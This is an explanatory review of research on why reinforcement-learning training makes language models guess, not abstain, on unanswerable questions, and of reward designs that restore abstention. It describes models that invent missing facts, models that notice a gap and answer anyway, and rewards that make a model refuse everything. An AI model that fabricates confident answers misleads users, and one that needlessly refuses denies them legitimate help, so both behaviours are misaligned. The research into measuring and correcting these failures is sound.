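Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing the right answer to a training question. A correct answer earns 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. The expected rewards are

guess: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

abstain: 0

Under this rule, abstaining never pays and a guess sometimes does. The developer can change this by giving a reward c for abstaining, a penalty λ for wrong answers, or both. With a success rate of p, a guess then pays better than abstaining only if

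p > (c + λ) / (1 + λ)

| Reward for abstaining (c) | Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | A guess pays above a success rate of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 65% |

At a success rate of 5%, a penalty of just over 0.05 is enough to make abstaining the better choice.

When the reward gives no incentive to abstain, GRPO can actively discourage it. If one guess in a group is right by chance, every other rollout gets a negative advantage, whether it gave a wrong answer or abstained. If no guess is right, the group has no effect on training, so training on such questions can reduce abstention but never increase it.

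This argument applies to questions that have an answer the model can't find. If a question has no answer, a guess is never rewarded either, so the model learns nothing from the group. Any habit of answering such questions would therefore have to carry over from hard questions that do have answers. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens, and how strongly.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

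*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, depend on recent events, ask for a personal opinion, leave out necessary facts or don't make clear what the user wants. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where their training had made them more accurate. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

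The model's reasoning often contained doubts, but the model still gave a definite answer. In other cases, it made up the missing fact and continued.

Both of these reasoning models learned from worked solutions rather than through reinforcement learning, so the 24% decline is only indirect evidence about RLVR. The Tülu 3 models provide more direct evidence because their developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the RLVR stage. But on questions with missing facts, it fell most sharply during the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage, so RLVR is not the only cause.

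The gap between reasoning and chat models persists in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of reasoning and chat models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning models were much better at answering than at abstaining, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. Overall, the chat versions were better at abstaining than at answering.

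### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of reinforcement learning directly. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, refusals of unanswerable questions fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this decline the hallucination tax.

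They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these through changes such as deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition, though a manual check found that about 13% of its changes had not worked as intended. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. None of the answerable tests covered general factual questions, so the model may also have become too quick to refuse factual questions that can be answered.

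Accuracy on answerable math problems mostly fell slightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 5 percentage points on school word problems and 7 on a set of 40 competition problems, but none on MATH-500. The smallest model barely learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

The reward rule helps explain the cost. Let u be the chance, as far as the model can tell, that a question is unanswerable, and let a be its chance of solving the question if an answer exists. Answering earns (1 − u)a on average and refusing earns u, so refusing pays better when

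u > a / (1 + a)

If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which ones, it should refuse any problem that it has less than an 11% chance of solving. If half are unanswerable, it should refuse everything. Real models can partly tell which problems are unanswerable, but making half the training problems unanswerable still lowered their average accuracy on answerable questions, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B.

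### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can fail to notice that information is missing, or it can notice and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately by having a language model read the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed that information was missing in 45.3% of unanswerable questions but abstained on only 18.6%. The second failure resembles the button experiments, in which a model worked out the right choice and then made a different one.

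Training with GRPO on a mixture that rewarded abstention raised these figures to 64.7% and 52.7%. Without this training, the original model also reached 52.7% abstention when instructed to check for missing information.

The paper's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if the verdict is no. Training rewards the model for the right verdict and for acting on it. DeepSeek's abstention rose to 88.5%, almost exactly the rate at which it noticed a problem, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. Qwen3-30B also acted on nearly every problem it noticed, but it still failed to notice more than a quarter of the problems.

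Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that very little training can be enough to teach a model to abstain. Their single training example asks for the price of a payphone call without giving the initial rate. A frozen copy of the model receives this question with a two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. The model learns to match the copy's token probabilities without being given the instruction, and the training uses no reward or correct answer.

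After ten updates on a single payphone question with its rate missing, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions across mathematics, history and science, up from 47.0%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The gain disappeared when the researchers put the rate back into the training example, so it depended on the missing fact. One payphone question can't have taught the model to find gaps in graduate-level science, so the training probably changed when the model uses an ability it already had. The method's effect depends on the example and the model. Training on two other unanswerable problems had almost no effect, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved only from 53.5% to 64.1%.

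False premises may be harder for models to detect than missing numbers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which assume something untrue. When asked directly whether a question's premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to the sound questions and 0.84 to the others. Such a small difference gives the model little basis for declining to answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes a related explanation, that models misread a faulty question as a similar one they can answer.

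### Rewards for refusing, explaining and asking

If a user leaves a necessary number out of a question, "I don't know" is of limited use because it doesn't tell them what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) therefore also reward the model for identifying the problem. On an unanswerable question, a refusal gets 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a second model confirms that the explanation names what is missing. On an answerable question, a correct answer gets 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal −1. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples of such replies, and then used GRPO with about 30% unanswerable questions.

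The table compares the result with the starting model and two variants. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and named the problem | Answerable: refused | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| No penalty for needless refusals | 82.4 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
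| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the starting model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, so learning to refuse left accuracy about 10 percentage points lower than training could have made it.

The penalty has the predicted effect. A model with no chance of solving a question would lose nothing by refusing if there were no penalty. The penalty means it can expect to gain from refusing only if it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. If it can't say what is wrong with the question, it must think that probability is above 77%.

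*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale. Asking for the missing fact earns 1, giving the answer as a formula that contains the unknown quantity earns 0.6, and simply abstaining earns 0.3. Answering on a stated assumption earns −0.3, and silently inventing the fact earns −1. On the paper's test of 274 problems, these five replies score 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, in that order.

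Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 before reinforcement learning and 8.7 after training on answerable problems alone. Training it to say "I don't know" raised the score to 48.7, and the graded rewards raised it to 51.7. A model that always abstained would score 50, so these averages show little sign that the model often asked questions. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 57.2, which is better evidence of more helpful replies. Compared with answer-only training, the graded rewards lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 2.4 points on school mathematics and 0.4 on AIME 2024. The share of unanswerable problems had a larger effect, and in shorter runs, raising it from 10% to 50% lowered the AIME score from 63.3% to 52.6%.

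One of their results doesn't fit the hallucination tax. When the prompt gave "I don't know" as a possible reply, Qwen3-8B correctly handled 74.1% of a set of unanswerable problems after answer-only training, up from 72.6%. Earlier supervised training on such problems may have protected this model. Answer-only training may thus change a model's default behavior more than its behavior when the prompt explicitly allows a refusal.

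### Shorter reasoning

The reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested on unanswerable questions needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify what was missing, and the rest was mostly wasted. In a small experiment, by contrast, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore penalise reasoning that continues after the model has spotted the gap:

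reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. "Correct" includes abstaining when no answer exists. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and then abstains gets 0.92 if its reasoning is 12 sentences long, but 0.63 if it is 40 sentences long.

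Training four models of 4 or 8 billion parameters with the new reward, on a mixture with about 60% unanswerable questions, improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for a simple length penalty. However, a reward for correctness alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Much of the improvement in abstention may therefore come from including unanswerable questions, and the clearest benefit of the new reward is that it reduces computation.

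### When abstaining takes over

A reward for abstaining can also stop a model from learning. Early in training, a model fails most tasks, so taking a guaranteed reward for abstaining earns more on average than attempting them. Once the model always abstains, it stops improving because it makes no attempts that could succeed. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw this in a maze with an easily reached safe square. With a reward of 0.3 or more for going there, a standard algorithm soon produced a policy that never tried to solve the maze. With a reward of 0.1, the policy almost stopped using the safe square.

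Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

where c sets the degree of caution. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the model can't give up entirely. Suppose its attempts succeed with probability p and it can't tell in advance which ones will. The best policy is then to attempt a share (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, or always if p is at least c. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.8, it attempts 21% of the time and abstains otherwise.

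Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on answerable mathematics problems, with a phrase in each prompt to set the level of caution. On AIME, changing the phrase from the least to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only about 3 percentage points. With the most cautious phrase, the model must have declined at least 73% of the problems, which would suit only users who can't check the answers.

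The caution also carried over to *AbstentionBench*, although every training problem had an answer. On a measure that counts both missed and needless abstentions, the cautious version scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for Alibaba's chat version of the model. Learning to decline problems that are too hard therefore seems to help the model with unanswerable ones.

### Tests of frontier models

The training experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters. Stronger models have done better in tests, but unevenly. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. Frontier models from the Claude and Gemini families wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 29% to 51% for open-weight models without extra training.

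Abstaining is harder when the model can't check a passage. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), models matched questions to a shared pool of answers from which the researchers had removed some of the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest error rate on every test, but it still chose an answer for 17% of the unanswerable questions about long texts, 38% of those in graduate-level science and 54% of those in a medical test with images. A model needs to know a good deal about a subject to see that none of the options is right, so some of these errors probably reflect a lack of knowledge and not just a tendency to answer anyway.

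Developers' choices also seem to affect whether a model challenges a nonsensical question. BullshitBench v2, which the model-comparison site Arena describes, asks 100 such questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and three language models judge whether the reply challenges the nonsense. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than any other company's. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from all companies accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, after which Anthropic's began to push back more than 70% of the time. One of the three judges was a Claude model, and all these models have newer successors. Other companies also trained their models heavily with reinforcement learning, so the large difference suggests that such training doesn't have to make a model accept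 a false premise.
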